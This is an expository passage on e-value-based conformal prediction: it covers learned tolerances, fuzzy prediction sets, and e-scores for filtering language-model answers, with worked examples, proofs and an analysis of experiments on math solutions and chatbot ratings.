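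The user also needs the average tolerance but sees only one tolerance per object. Gauthier and colleagues estimate the average by leaving out each calibration example in turn, computing the tolerance that the backward method would report if that example were new, and averaging the results. On CIFAR-10, the estimates were close to the true average and improved with more data. However, the explicit error bound is of little use. If the largest possible score is ten times the smallest, the bound for 5,000 examples is above 5, although both the estimate and the true average lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 64 million examples.

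As Gauthier and colleagues point out, there is an easier way if the size of the set is constant. The user can count how often the model's top three labels include the true one on the calibration data. For independent examples, this estimates the coverage directly, without e-values or a Taylor approximation. E-values help only if the permitted size varies with the data, or if the user wants a separate tolerance for each object.

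An appendix to the backward paper avoids the approximation. A miss means that $\tilde\alpha E \ge 1$, where $E$ is the e-value of the true label, so Markov's inequality and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{miss}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha E] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[E^2]} .$$

With plenty of calibration data, the last factor is close to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}/\mathbb{E}[S]$, where $S$ is the raw score of a true label. It is large when most scores are tiny and a few are not, which is typical of a good classifier. If 90% of the scores are 0.01 and the rest are 2, the factor is about 3, and a user who always states a tolerance of 0.05 can claim only that the sets miss the true label at most 15% of the time. The exact statement holds for any pattern of tolerances, but it is often too weak to be useful.

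### Training a network to choose the tolerance

A strict limit on size can force a high tolerance on a difficult object. Gauthier and colleagues' later method, a coverage policy, instead trains a small neural network to balance the two. The network receives the sum of the calibration scores and the scores of all candidate labels for the new object, and outputs a tolerance. To train it, they again leave out one calibration example at a time and build the set for that example from the others. The network learns to minimise the average of

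$$\text{size of the set} + \lambda\,\tilde\alpha ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ favours lower tolerances and therefore larger sets. Training needs smooth functions, so they replace the count of labels with a smooth approximation. The user does not have to guess $\lambda$. She can name an average size, and the algorithm doubles or halves $\lambda$ until it has values on both sides of the target, then narrows the gap. With a target of two labels, it settled on a $\lambda$ of 65, and the sets for 100 test images contained 2.07 labels on average.

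The network trains on the same examples that later calibrate the sets. E-values allow this because their guarantee holds however the tolerance depends on the calibration data. Reusing the examples would break a guarantee based on ranks, and Cherian and colleagues needed separate data to learn their tolerances.

A test of this method also gives the clearest measurement of how much larger e-values make prediction sets on an ordinary task. Gauthier and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with 100 calibration images and a classifier with 91.1% accuracy. They compared the learned tolerances with two methods that applied the average of those tolerances to every image. The table shows the average number of labels per set over five calibration sets, with 100 test images each.

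| Method | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values, learned tolerance | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| E-values, single tolerance | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| Ranks, single tolerance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

At the same tolerance, e-values gave sets that were between 31% and 63% larger than those from ranks. Learning the tolerance removed between a sixth and two fifths of this difference, but the gain was larger than the variation between the five runs only at $\lambda = 50$, not at $\lambda = 5$ or $\lambda = 10$. Where the average size of the rank-based sets was below 1, some sets were empty (at least 4% of them for $\lambda = 5$), which no user would want. But ranks also gave smaller sets at $\lambda = 50$, where their average size was above 1.

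The rank-based comparison used a single tolerance taken from the learned policy, so someone using ranks would have needed another way to find it. Gauthier and colleagues concede that there often is one. An organisation that has already used conformal prediction on similar data can work out a good tolerance from its records and fix it. They say ranks may then be preferable.

### A level for every candidate

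The methods of Gauthier and colleagues compute an e-value for each label and then reduce these to a set and one tolerance. Koning and van Meer (2026), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, report the e-values themselves. Each label $y$ then has a level $1/E_y$, the smallest tolerance at which a reader can exclude it. For the photo of the cat, the fuzzy prediction set is the last column of the table. A reader with a tolerance of 0.05 excludes the rabbit, and one with a tolerance of 0.1 excludes everything but the cat. Neither has to tell the analyst their tolerance beforehand, and the expected size distortion is at most 1 however they choose it.

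An ordinary prediction set is a special case of a fuzzy one in which every e-value is 0 or $1/\alpha$, so it excludes nothing at tolerances below $\alpha$. Averaging the e-values of several ordinary sets also gives a fuzzy set. If an analyst averages the rank-based sets for 0.01 and 0.05, labels with a p-value of at most 0.01 get an e-value of $(100+20)/2 = 60$, and those with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 get $20/2 = 10$. The reader can then exclude labels at tolerances of $1/60$ (about 0.017) and $1/10$, instead of 0.01 and 0.05.

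Koning and van Meer also offer a way to choose the scale of the scores, which the ratio leaves open. The analyst specifies a utility function for the value she places on each additional unit of evidence against a wrong label, and the theory gives the e-values with the highest expected utility. If utility grows in proportion to the evidence up to $1/\alpha$ and then stays constant, the best e-values reproduce the rank-based set for that $\alpha$. If every tenfold increase in evidence is equally valuable, the best e-value is a ratio whose scores are likelihood ratios. Other utility functions lead to the same ratio with those scores raised to a higher or lower power, much like the powers of the prediction error above.

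Koning and van Meer illustrate the choice of utility function with a handwritten "d" from the same collection of 62 characters. The rank-like utility, capped at 1,000, left four candidates (d, 0, G and b) at any level from 0.001 upwards, and all 62 below that. A utility function that gives some weight to weaker evidence left only the correct "d" from 0.01 upwards, but it needed a level of 0.00125, a quarter higher, to narrow the set to the same four. The uncapped logarithm, the usual choice in research on e-values, did worse for this purpose because it still left at least 13 characters at levels below 0.1, although it gave very strong evidence against some of the others. The example uses one image, so it shows how the trade-off works but not how large it usually is. They leave open which utility function suits which decision.

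## October 2025: e-scores for language model answers

Dhillon and colleagues give each answer from a language model an e-score, which is the smallest tolerance at which a user can keep the answer. A fuzzy prediction set also gives each label a level, but that level is the smallest tolerance at which a user can exclude the label. Dhillon and colleagues released the method in October 2025 and published it in May 2026 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

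The direction changes because the hypothesis is now that the answer is incorrect, so a user who rejects the hypothesis keeps the answer. The method compares each new answer with incorrect answers in the calibration data. If the new answer looks much better than they do, its e-value is large and its e-score, the reciprocal of the e-value, is small.

*Assessing Generative AI Systems Using E-Scores*, a magazine article by Dhillon, Pandeva and Curth, describes the score as measuring "evidence of incorrectness". Low scores are associated with reliable answers, but a high score shows only that there is little evidence that the answer is correct.

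### From one response to a list of scores

As in the problem about Seth's age, the method treats every initial run of steps in a response as a separate answer. A response that cannot be split counts as one answer. An oracle, which can be a human expert, a checking program or a rule applied to ratings, labels each answer as correct or incorrect. For a step-by-step solution, it only has to find the first wrong step, because every partial answer that includes that step is incorrect.

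Later work with a fixed tolerance gives some idea of what users gain from partial answers. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) keep the longest run of initial steps whose risk scores are all below a calibrated threshold. At a tolerance of 0.05, this method kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% when keeping or discarding whole solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the shares were 81.6% and 77.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

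For new prompts the oracle's labels are unknown, so the method needs an oracle estimator, a model that predicts the probability $\hat o$ that an answer is correct. If the estimator scores single steps, as some do, the method multiplies the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are correct. Since no factor exceeds 1, adding a step never raises the estimated probability, and the user always keeps an unbroken run of steps from the beginning.

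Multiplying the step probabilities also makes long solutions look doubtful. If each of twenty steps has a probability of 0.97, the product is 0.54. The product is correct if the probabilities are accurate, but small errors in them build up. The method of Cheung and colleagues depends only on the riskiest step so far, and one could build e-scores on that as well.

A transformation then turns $\hat o$ into a non-negative value $f$, which is high for answers that look correct. The rest of the algorithm is short:

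1. For each of the $n$ calibration prompts, find the highest $f$ among the incorrect answers. Call it $f^*_i$, and set it to 0 if the prompt has no incorrect answer.
2. Add these values to get the calibration sum $S$.
3. Generate a response to the new prompt and compute $f$ for each partial answer.
4. Give each partial answer the e-score

$$s = \left(\frac{(n+1)\,f}{f+S}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n+1}\left(1+\frac{S}{f}\right) .$$

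The user sees all the answers with their e-scores, chooses a tolerance, and keeps the answers whose e-scores do not exceed it. The fraction inside the brackets is the ratio from 1998, with the new answer's $f$ in place of the new raw score.

### A worked example

Suppose nine calibration prompts have values of 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, which sum to $S = 4$. The three zeros come from prompts without an incorrect answer. Here $f$ is the odds of correctness, $\hat o/(1-\hat o)$. The model answers a new prompt in four steps, and the estimator gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.82, 0.63 and 0.40.

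| Partial answer | Estimated probability | f (odds) | E-value | E-score | P-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.97 | 36 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Steps 1–2 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Steps 1–3 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Steps 1–4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The first two answers have the same p-score because both look better than every incorrect answer in the calibration data. Their e-scores differ because the e-score also depends on how much better they look. At a tolerance of 0.1 fixed in advance, filtering by p-score would keep both answers, while filtering by e-score would keep neither.

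The minimum possible e-score is $1/(n+1)$, here 0.1, and an answer gets it only if $S$ is 0. With a lot of calibration data, this minimum hardly matters, and the e-score is close to the average calibration value divided by $f$. If that average stays at 0.44, as in the example, an answer needs odds of about 9, or an estimated probability of 0.9, to get an e-score of 0.05.

An e-score is above 1 when $f$ is below the average calibration value. In the example, the full response has odds of 0.25, which is below the average of 0.44. A user can keep such an answer only by setting a tolerance above 1, which provides no guarantee because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

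The three prompts without incorrect answers contribute zeros but still count toward $n$. Without them, $n$ would be 6 and the e-score of the first two steps would rise from 0.2 to 0.29. Keeping them is legitimate because the guarantee averages over all prompts, including those where the user cannot make an error. But an answer can then get a low e-score partly because the model is usually right on similar prompts.

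### Why the guarantee holds

Dhillon and colleagues prove that if the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, the expected size distortion is at most 1, however the user chooses the tolerance.

The worst tolerance, as with p-scores, is the lowest score $m$ among the incorrect answers to the new prompt. An error then contributes at most $1/m$ to the expected size distortion. If all the answers are correct, every tolerance contributes 0.

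Next, rewrite $1/m$. It is the largest e-value among the incorrect answers. The calibration sum is the same for all of them, and

$$\frac{d}{df}\,\frac{(n+1)f}{f+S} = \frac{(n+1)S}{(f+S)^2} \ge 0 ,$$

so the largest e-value belongs to the incorrect answer with the highest $f$. This highest value is $f^*_{n+1}$, the number that the new prompt would have contributed if it had been a calibration prompt. Therefore

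$$\frac1m = \frac{(n+1)\,f^*_{n+1}}{f^*_1+\dots+f^*_n+f^*_{n+1}} .$$

Nobody can compute this for a real prompt, because the labels are unknown, but the proof needs only its average.

Finally, the $n+1$ values come from exchangeable prompts by the same procedure, so this is the ratio e-value, whose average is at most 1. When every value is 0, Dhillon and colleagues set the ratio to 0, while Vovk sets it to 1. Both choices are valid.

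Suppose the new prompt in the example has $f^*_{10} = 4$, so the ten values add up to 8. Under exchangeability, each of the ten prompts was equally likely to be the new one. The table shows what the worst tolerance would contribute to the average in each case.

| Highest f among incorrect answers | E-scores | P-scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
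| 0.2 (two prompts) | 0.25 each | 1.67 each |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.43 |
| No incorrect answer (three prompts) | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over ten prompts** | **1** | **2.56** |

If each response is a single answer, a user who accepts every answer and states its e-score as the tolerance has an expected size distortion of exactly 1, the maximum the theorem allows, except when every value is 0. If the tolerance is fixed, the theorem reduces to the usual guarantee that the probability of an error is at most $\alpha$.

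The steps of a response can depend on each other in any way, because the proof uses only one number for each prompt. The user may also discard answers that the filter keeps, for any reason, since this cannot add errors.

### What a bad estimator costs

The proof does not require $\hat o$ to be accurate. A poor estimator gives high values to incorrect answers in the calibration data as well as to new ones, so the calibration sum grows, which raises all the e-scores.

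In the example, six of the nine calibration prompts have an incorrect answer. If the estimator gives every answer the same value $f$, the sum is $6f$ and every new answer gets an e-score of $(1+6)/10 = 0.7$. The user learns roughly how often the model's responses contain an error, but not which answers are wrong. A perfect estimator would give all incorrect answers a value of 0, so every correct answer would get the smallest possible e-score, 0.1.

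The estimator must be independent of the calibration data. If it had memorised the calibration labels, it would give the incorrect calibration answers values near 0, and $S$ would be far too small. New answers would then get e-scores close to the minimum whether or not they were correct.

Standard measures of accuracy can be an unreliable guide for choosing between estimators. Cheung and colleagues tested various scoring rules on six collections of solutions labelled step by step. In several comparisons, the rule that was better at telling wrong steps from right ones kept a smaller part of the solutions at a tolerance of 0.05. The same could plausibly happen with e-scores, because each calibration prompt contributes only its best-looking incorrect answer, and an estimator that ranks most steps well can still be very confident about a few wrong ones.

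### Three scales for the estimate

Dhillon and colleagues consider three transformations of the estimated probability: $\hat o$ itself, the inverse $1/(1-\hat o)$, and the odds $\hat o/(1-\hat o)$. All three put the answers in the same order, so the p-scores are identical, but the e-scores differ. The table shows all three for the example, and the last column combines them by averaging the three e-values and taking the reciprocal.

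| Estimated probability | Probability | Inverse | Odds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.20 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.14 |

With the plain probability, $f$ cannot exceed 1, so no answer can score below $(1+S)/(n+1)$. In the example this limit is 0.29, and more data of the same kind would lower it only to about 0.21. The inverse and the odds have no such limit, so an estimator that is nearly certain can produce lower scores.

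There is a theoretical argument for the odds. Suppose that each response is a single answer, that $\hat o$ is the true probability of correctness, and that calibration data are plentiful. An answer's e-value is then $f$ divided by the average calibration value. Raising $f$ by 1% for all answers with a certain $\hat o$ raises their e-values by 1%. It also raises the calibration average, which lowers everyone's e-values, by an amount proportional to $(1-\hat o)f$, since only incorrect answers count there. If the aim is to make the average logarithm of the e-value as large as possible among correct answers, the gain is proportional to $\hat o$. At the best choice of $f$, gain and cost balance for every $\hat o$, so

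$$\hat o \propto (1-\hat o)\,f , \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad f \propto \frac{\hat o}{1-\hat o} .$$

If the aim counts correct and incorrect answers alike, the gain is the same for every $\hat o$ and the best choice is the inverse. Vovk (2026), in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, reports corresponding results for classification in general and considers the criterion that leads to the odds more natural. That seems right here, since low e-scores for incorrect answers are undesirable.

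However, the argument depends on the logarithm. Koning and van Meer point out that researchers usually choose the logarithm for long sequences of data, whereas conformal prediction typically deals with a single batch. They also note that, for exchangeable data, every e-value worth considering has the ratio form, so the only choice left is $f$. They find little guidance on how to choose it.

The argument also assumes accurate probabilities, and a single overconfident estimate can greatly raise an e-score based on odds. With 999 calibration prompts that repeat the nine values of the example 111 times, an answer with an estimated probability of 0.97 gets an e-score of 0.013 on the odds scale. If one of the prompts without an incorrect answer is replaced by a prompt that has one, with an estimated probability of 0.9999, the odds for that answer are 9,999, more than twenty times the previous total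 of 444. The e-score rises to 0.29, while the p-score only moves from 0.001 to 0.002. With the plain probability as $f$, the e-score stays at 0.22.

A user can limit this damage by capping the estimated probability at, say, 0.99 before computing the odds. The e-score after the mistake is then 0.016. The guarantee still holds, because it allows any non-negative $f$ that the user fixes without looking at the calibration data or the new answer. But the e-scores no longer distinguish between answers whose estimated probabilities exceed the cap.

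### Averaging the three

Dhillon and colleagues use the combined e-score by default so that users do not have to choose a transformation. The combined e-value is an average of three e-values, so when a prompt has several incorrect answers, the largest combined e-value among them cannot exceed the average of the three separate maxima. Each of those maxima averages at most 1 over prompts, so the largest combined e-value does too. The same argument holds for any number of e-scores, including ones from different estimators.

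Since e-values are never negative, the average of the three is at least a third of the largest, so the combined e-score is at most three times the lowest of the three e-scores. In the example with 999 prompts, the combined e-score is 0.027 before the overconfident mistake, about twice the e-score from the odds. After the mistake it is 0.27, a little better than with the odds alone.

Taking the lowest of the three e-scores for each answer would not be valid, because the guarantee covers each transformation separately and not the best of them. Averaging the e-scores directly would be valid, but the result would be higher than necessary, at 0.18 instead of 0.15 for the first step in the example.

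Vovk and Wang show that the average is essentially the best symmetric way to merge e-values. Whenever another symmetric rule that is always valid gives a merged e-value above 1, the average is at least as large. P-values are harder to combine. Vovk notes that their average must be doubled to give a valid p-value.

### Two ways to choose the tolerance afterwards

The theorem allows any rule for choosing the tolerance, but Dhillon and colleagues describe two that they expect users to follow.

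Under the ceiling rule, the user sets a maximum tolerance in advance, keeps the answers with scores up to that maximum, and then lowers the stated tolerance to the largest score she kept. With a ceiling of 0.3 and the e-scores from the odds (0.11, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.7), she keeps the first two answers and states a tolerance of 0.2, the lowest she can state without changing the set. The user in the problem about Seth's age did the same when she replaced 0.1 with 0.01. If every answer scores above the ceiling, she keeps nothing and cannot make an error.

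Under the fixed-share rule, the user decides what fraction of the partial answers to keep, rounds the number of answers up, and states the largest score among them. She states 0.2 to keep half of the four answers, 0.5 to keep three quarters, and 1.7 to keep the whole response. If a response is a single answer, any share above zero keeps it, so the rule is useful only when there are several partial answers.

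As with other post-hoc p-values, replacing a score such as 1.7 with 1 breaks the guarantee for someone who keeps the answer. In the table of ten prompts, this replacement would raise the average for e-scores from 1 to 1.28. This problem does not occur under the ceiling rule, because the ceiling is at most 1.

Both rules can reach the worst case. E-scores rise with the length of a partial answer, so the incorrect partial answer with the lowest score is the one that ends with the first wrong step. A user who keeps exactly one step too many states that score as her tolerance, and her error then counts the most. If she keeps several steps too many, she states a higher tolerance and the same error counts less.

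### Reordered steps and repeated attempts

Dhillon and colleagues extend the theorem from the initial parts of a response to the initial parts of every possible reordering of its steps. This raises the number of possible answers from 5 to 325 for a response with five steps, and to almost ten million for one with ten. The larger collection includes every answer that the earlier filters consider. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter can keep any selection of claims regardless of order, and the method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues can keep steps in any order that respects their dependence on each other.

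The proof does not change, because each prompt still contributes one number, the highest $f$ among its incorrect answers. But with more incorrect answers, that number can only grow, and the e-scores grow with it. The oracle must also label many more answers. For separate factual claims, it does not need to check combinations if an answer is incorrect whenever it contains a false claim and $f$ comes from a product of probabilities. Adding claims to a false one then cannot raise $f$, so the highest value among incorrect answers always belongs to a single false claim.

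A user may prefer a smaller collection of answers, and Dhillon and colleagues use only the initial parts in the original order for their math problems. The calibration prompts must have at least the same kinds of answers as the new prompt. Calibrating on the full collection and scoring only part of it keeps the guarantee but makes the e-scores higher than necessary. Calibrating on part of the collection and scoring all of it can break the guarantee, because the new prompt then has more chances to produce an incorrect answer that looks good.

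Asking the model repeatedly until an answer gets a low e-score weakens the guarantee. If each calibration prompt had one response and a user makes up to five attempts, the theorem limits the expected size distortion only to 5, the sum of the limits for the separate attempts. The user can restore the limit of 1 by generating five responses to each calibration prompt and treating all the answers to a prompt as one collection.

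### Computing cost

Dhillon and colleagues point out that e-scores take less memory and time than p-scores. A p-score compares $f$ with all $n$ calibration values, whereas an e-score uses only their sum, which the user computes once. The combined e-score uses three sums. An organisation could therefore publish $n$ and the sums so that others can compute e-scores without seeing its calibration data.

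In practice, e-scores save little time over p-scores. If the user sorts the calibration values once, computing a p-score with 10,000 calibration prompts takes about 14 comparisons, and storing the values takes less than a tenth of a megabyte. Both kinds of score also require generating the response and running the oracle estimator, which take far more computation.

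## 2025 to 2026: experiments comparing e-scores with p-scores

Dhillon and colleagues compared e-scores with p-scores on math solutions that human experts had checked and on chatbot answers that GPT-4 had rated. They used existing labels and estimators, so they did not have to train anything.

### Math solutions and process reward models

The problem about Seth's age comes from the first of these collections, *ProcessBench*. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five experts agreed on the mark.

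The estimators for this task were two process reward models, language models trained to judge every step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Zheng and colleagues trained one of them, based on Alibaba's Qwen, on steps that people had labelled. The other, Math-Shepherd, was trained on automatic labels, which are based on how often a model that continues from a step reaches the right final answer. These labels can mislead, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer to school problems, and in 51.8% of those that did so for the hardest set of Olympiad problems.

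Zheng and colleagues measured how well each model finds the first mistake in faulty solutions and recognises sound ones. On the harmonic mean of the two accuracies (maximum 100), the Qwen model scored 56.5 and Math-Shepherd 31.5. Automatic labels were still a poor substitute for human ones two years later, when a model trained on them again did very badly on this test in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

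### Chatbot answers rated by GPT-4

The second collection comes from *UltraFeedback*, for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sent each prompt to four models chosen at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Dhillon and colleagues made two tasks from these ratings. In the first, an answer is correct if it scores at least 4 for both helpfulness and instruction following. In the second, which uses questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, an answer must score 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. In both tasks, each answer is judged only as a whole.

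The estimator was UltraRM, a model that Cui and colleagues had trained to predict which of two answers to a prompt is better. It gives each answer a number $r$, which Dhillon and colleagues converted to a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-r})$. This probability has a weak basis because UltraRM's training depends only on the difference between the numbers for two answers. Adding 3 to every number would change the probabilities substantially without affecting the training. The e-score guarantee does not require accurate probabilities, so UltraRM is a useful test of that property.

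### The worst tolerance for every prompt

In all four comparisons, Dhillon and colleagues randomly split the data evenly between calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 100 splits. They first computed the worst case, in which the user's tolerance for each prompt is the lowest score among its wrong answers. The table shows the expected size distortion, which should be at most 1.

| Score | Math, Qwen model | Math, Math-Shepherd | Helpfulness and instructions | Honesty and truthfulness |
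|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-score | 7.21 | 7.46 | 9.60 | 7.55 |
| Randomised p-score | 15.80 | 13.96 | 15.91 | 14.92 |
| E-score, probability | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E-score, inverse | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| E-score, odds | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| E-score, combined | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Unconverted, probability | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Unconverted, inverse | 1.89 | 1.30 | 2.25 | 5.42 |
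| Unconverted, odds | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 4.82 |

The randomised p-score multiplies the new answer's own contribution to its rank by a random number between 0 and 1. This makes the error rate equal the tolerance when the tolerance is fixed in advance, but it also allows p-scores arbitrarily close to 0, so the true worst-case average is infinite. The measured values of 14 to 16 are finite only because the experiment had a finite number of draws, and more splits would tend to raise them.

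The unconverted scores are the uncalibrated reciprocals of the three transformed estimates. On the inverse scale, the score is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. If that estimate were accurate and each response were a single answer, the average would be exactly 1, because an answer with a 2% chance of being wrong would count as 50 on 2% of occasions. The values of 2.25 and 5.42 therefore show that UltraRM badly underestimates the risk for at least some answers. On the plain probability scale, the bound holds only because the unconverted score is never below 1, which means the user can keep nothing at any meaningful tolerance.

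One e-score average, 1.05, is clearly above the limit of 1. This looks like sampling noise rather than a failure of the theorem. In that task, three quarters of the test answers contributed at most 0.01 each, so the average depends on a small number of wrong answers that UltraRM rated very highly. Take an extreme case, in which the odds of one wrong answer exceed those of all the others combined:

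- If that answer is in the test half, it adds about 1 to the average by itself, and the other answers add about 1 more.
- If it is in the calibration half, it makes the calibration sum so large that every e-value is close to 0.

The average for a single split is then about 2 or about 0. Over 100 splits the standard error is 0.1, so chance alone could easily produce a result of 1.05.

The interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of the individual results, also show how uneven the contributions are. For p-scores, the range is 0 to about 4 in every task. The lower end is 0 because at least a quarter of the examples have no wrong answer. The upper end is about 4 because a wrong answer gets a p-score of 0.25 or less in a quarter of cases, and $1/0.25 = 4$. The averages of 7 to 10 are far above this range, so they too come mostly from rare, very low scores. For the combined e-score, the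 upper end is 1.12 and 1.18 on the math tasks and 0.19 on the other two.

### Two details in the numbers

All three e-score scales should average 1 in the worst case, but the inverse scale averages less, possibly because of a programming error. The algorithm assigns a value of 0 to a calibration prompt without a wrong answer. If the program instead applied the inverse transformation to an estimated probability of 0, it would get 1, and the averages would be about 0.79, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.93, close to the values in the table. This error would make the e-scores higher than necessary but leave the guarantee intact. It would also explain why the worst-case average of the combined e-score, which is the mean of the other three, is below 1 in three tasks.

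The other detail is that Dhillon and colleagues may have labeled every math solution with a right final answer as free of mistakes. The unconverted inverse and odds scores contribute amounts that differ by exactly 1 for a prompt with a wrong answer, and both contribute 0 for any other prompt. The difference between the two averages is therefore the share of prompts with a wrong answer, which is 50% for both process reward models. Half of the final answers in the collection are wrong, but the experts of Zheng and colleagues found a mistake in 65% of the solutions. The e-score guarantee holds for any labels, but precision and recall would be different with the experts' labels.

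### How confident the estimator has to be

The worst-case averages for the unconverted scores are also the average calibration values, because both use the wrong answer to each prompt that the estimator rates most likely to be correct. With plenty of calibration data, an e-score is roughly this average divided by the new answer's value. Given the averages in the table, an e-score of 0.05 on the odds scale requires an estimated probability of correctness of about 97% with the Qwen model, 94% with Math-Shepherd, 97% in the helpfulness task and 99% in the honesty task.

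The better estimator is the one for which more correct answers reach the required value, and Math-Shepherd's lower requirement doesn't guarantee that. On the plain probability scale, no answer in any of the tasks can reach an e-score of 0.05, because the lowest possible e-scores are about 0.24 and 0.20 for math and 0.07 and 0.09 for the chatbot answers.

### Tolerances that users might choose

Dhillon and colleagues also simulated the two rules they expect users to follow. They tested the ceiling rule on all tasks, with ceilings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also tested the fixed-share rule on the math solutions, with shares over the same range. The expected size distortion stayed at or below about 1 throughout with e-scores, but exceeded 1 with p-scores unless the user kept nothing.

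They then compared the average error with the average stated tolerance. With e-scores, the error was lower than the tolerance or about equal to it, which the theorem does not guarantee. With p-scores, the error was higher. The p-score result is expected under the ceiling rule, because filtering by p-score produces errors nearly as often as the ceiling allows, and the user then lowers her stated tolerance without making fewer errors.

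The third comparison used precision, the share of kept answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the user keeps. The curves for e-scores and p-scores coincide because both scores rank answers by estimated probability. Under the fixed-share rule, the user keeps the same answers with either score, apart from ties, but states a different tolerance.

Under the ceiling rule, the e-score curve stops earlier than the p-score curve. A ceiling of 1 keeps every answer when p-scores are used, because they never exceed 1. E-scores can be higher than 1, and with the Qwen model and the odds scale, the same ceiling removes every answer with an estimated probability below about 58%. A user therefore cannot always get high recall with a meaningful tolerance.

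Switching from p-scores to e-scores thus changes what a user may claim about the answers she keeps, but does not help her find correct ones. A better estimator does help, as the Qwen model gave higher precision and recall than Math-Shepherd, although the worst-case size distortion was nearly the same for both.

### What random splits leave untested

A random split makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable. The average of 1 for e-scores then follows from the arithmetic of the ratio, and would hold even if the estimator produced random numbers. The experiment is a good check of the proof and the program, and it measures how badly p-scores do on realistic data. But it cannot show whether a user's next prompt will resemble her calibration prompts.

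In the chatbot tasks, the split probably also made the test easier than real use. The helpfulness task draws on 10,000 prompts. If 5,000 of them had been used for calibration, with one example each, the worst case for p-scores could not have exceeded 9.1 on average, but the measured value is 9.60. Dhillon and colleagues therefore seem to have counted each of the four answers to a prompt as a separate example. Some answers to a test prompt would then be in the calibration half, whereas a real user's prompt is usually new.

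Cui and colleagues had also trained UltraRM on the experiment's data, UltraFeedback, which supplied 340,025 of the 749,702 training comparisons. The e-score method requires an estimator that is independent of the calibration data. The overlap did not break the guarantee in the experiment, because the training data included the calibration and test answers alike. For new prompts, whose answers were not in the training data, the e-scores could be too low.

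The answers come from many models, all from 2023 and 2024. A user normally asks a single model. A newer model will make fewer mistakes, which lowers the calibration sum, but if its remaining mistakes are more convincing, they raise the sum. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, so a user has to collect new calibration data for the model she uses.

### Wrong labels

In the chatbot tasks, an answer counts as "correct" if GPT-4 rated it highly. Cui and colleagues asked three people to compare 400 pairs of answers and choose a winner or a tie. GPT-4 agreed with individual people 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The people agreed with one another only 55% to 58% of the time, so differences in taste explain much of the disagreement. But on reasoning tasks, GPT-4 judged one model more harshly than did an expert who had worked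 out the right answers.

UltraRM learned from the same ratings, so it probably shares some of GPT-4's mistakes. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that shared errors systematically distort a common measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, while errors unrelated to the scores only add noise. Their main example was answer length, which influenced both the scores and several automatic ways of judging correctness. UltraRM's precision and recall may therefore be lower when people judge the answers.

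*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) tested how random errors in calibration labels affect another conformal filter, applied to a model's claims about images. With 15% of the labels flipped, the share of false claims among those kept fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%, but the share of responses with no claims left rose from 25% to 77%. The flipped labels made the model look less accurate than it was, so the method chose a stricter threshold.

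Random label flips should also make e-scores more conservative, and may affect them more than p-scores. If the labeller marked a correct answer with an estimated probability of 0.99 as wrong in 1% of calibration prompts, each mistake would add about 99 to the calibration sum on the odds scale. With the Qwen model, the average calibration value would rise from 1.39 to about 2.4 and e-scores would rise by about 70%, while no p-score would rise by more than 0.01.

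The dangerous labelling mistake is marking wrong answers as correct. If each response is a single answer and the labeller misses a fifth of the wrong ones at random, the calibration sum falls by a fifth and the limit on expected size distortion rises from 1 to about 1.25. The limit can rise much further if the labeller misses the most convincing wrong answers. In the honesty task, nearly all of the calibration sum on the odds scale comes from less than a quarter of the answers, so a labeller fooled by the same answers as the estimator would remove most of the sum.

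For a tolerance fixed in advance, the damage has a simple limit. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent can rely on its own predictions, proves that an error bound of $\alpha$ weakens to $\alpha + \beta$ if the labels understate the true error with probability at most $\beta$. The same argument gives a limit for e-scores. If a user never states a tolerance below $a$, each overlooked error counts as at most $1/a$, so the expected size distortion is at most

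$$1 + \frac{\beta}{a} .$$

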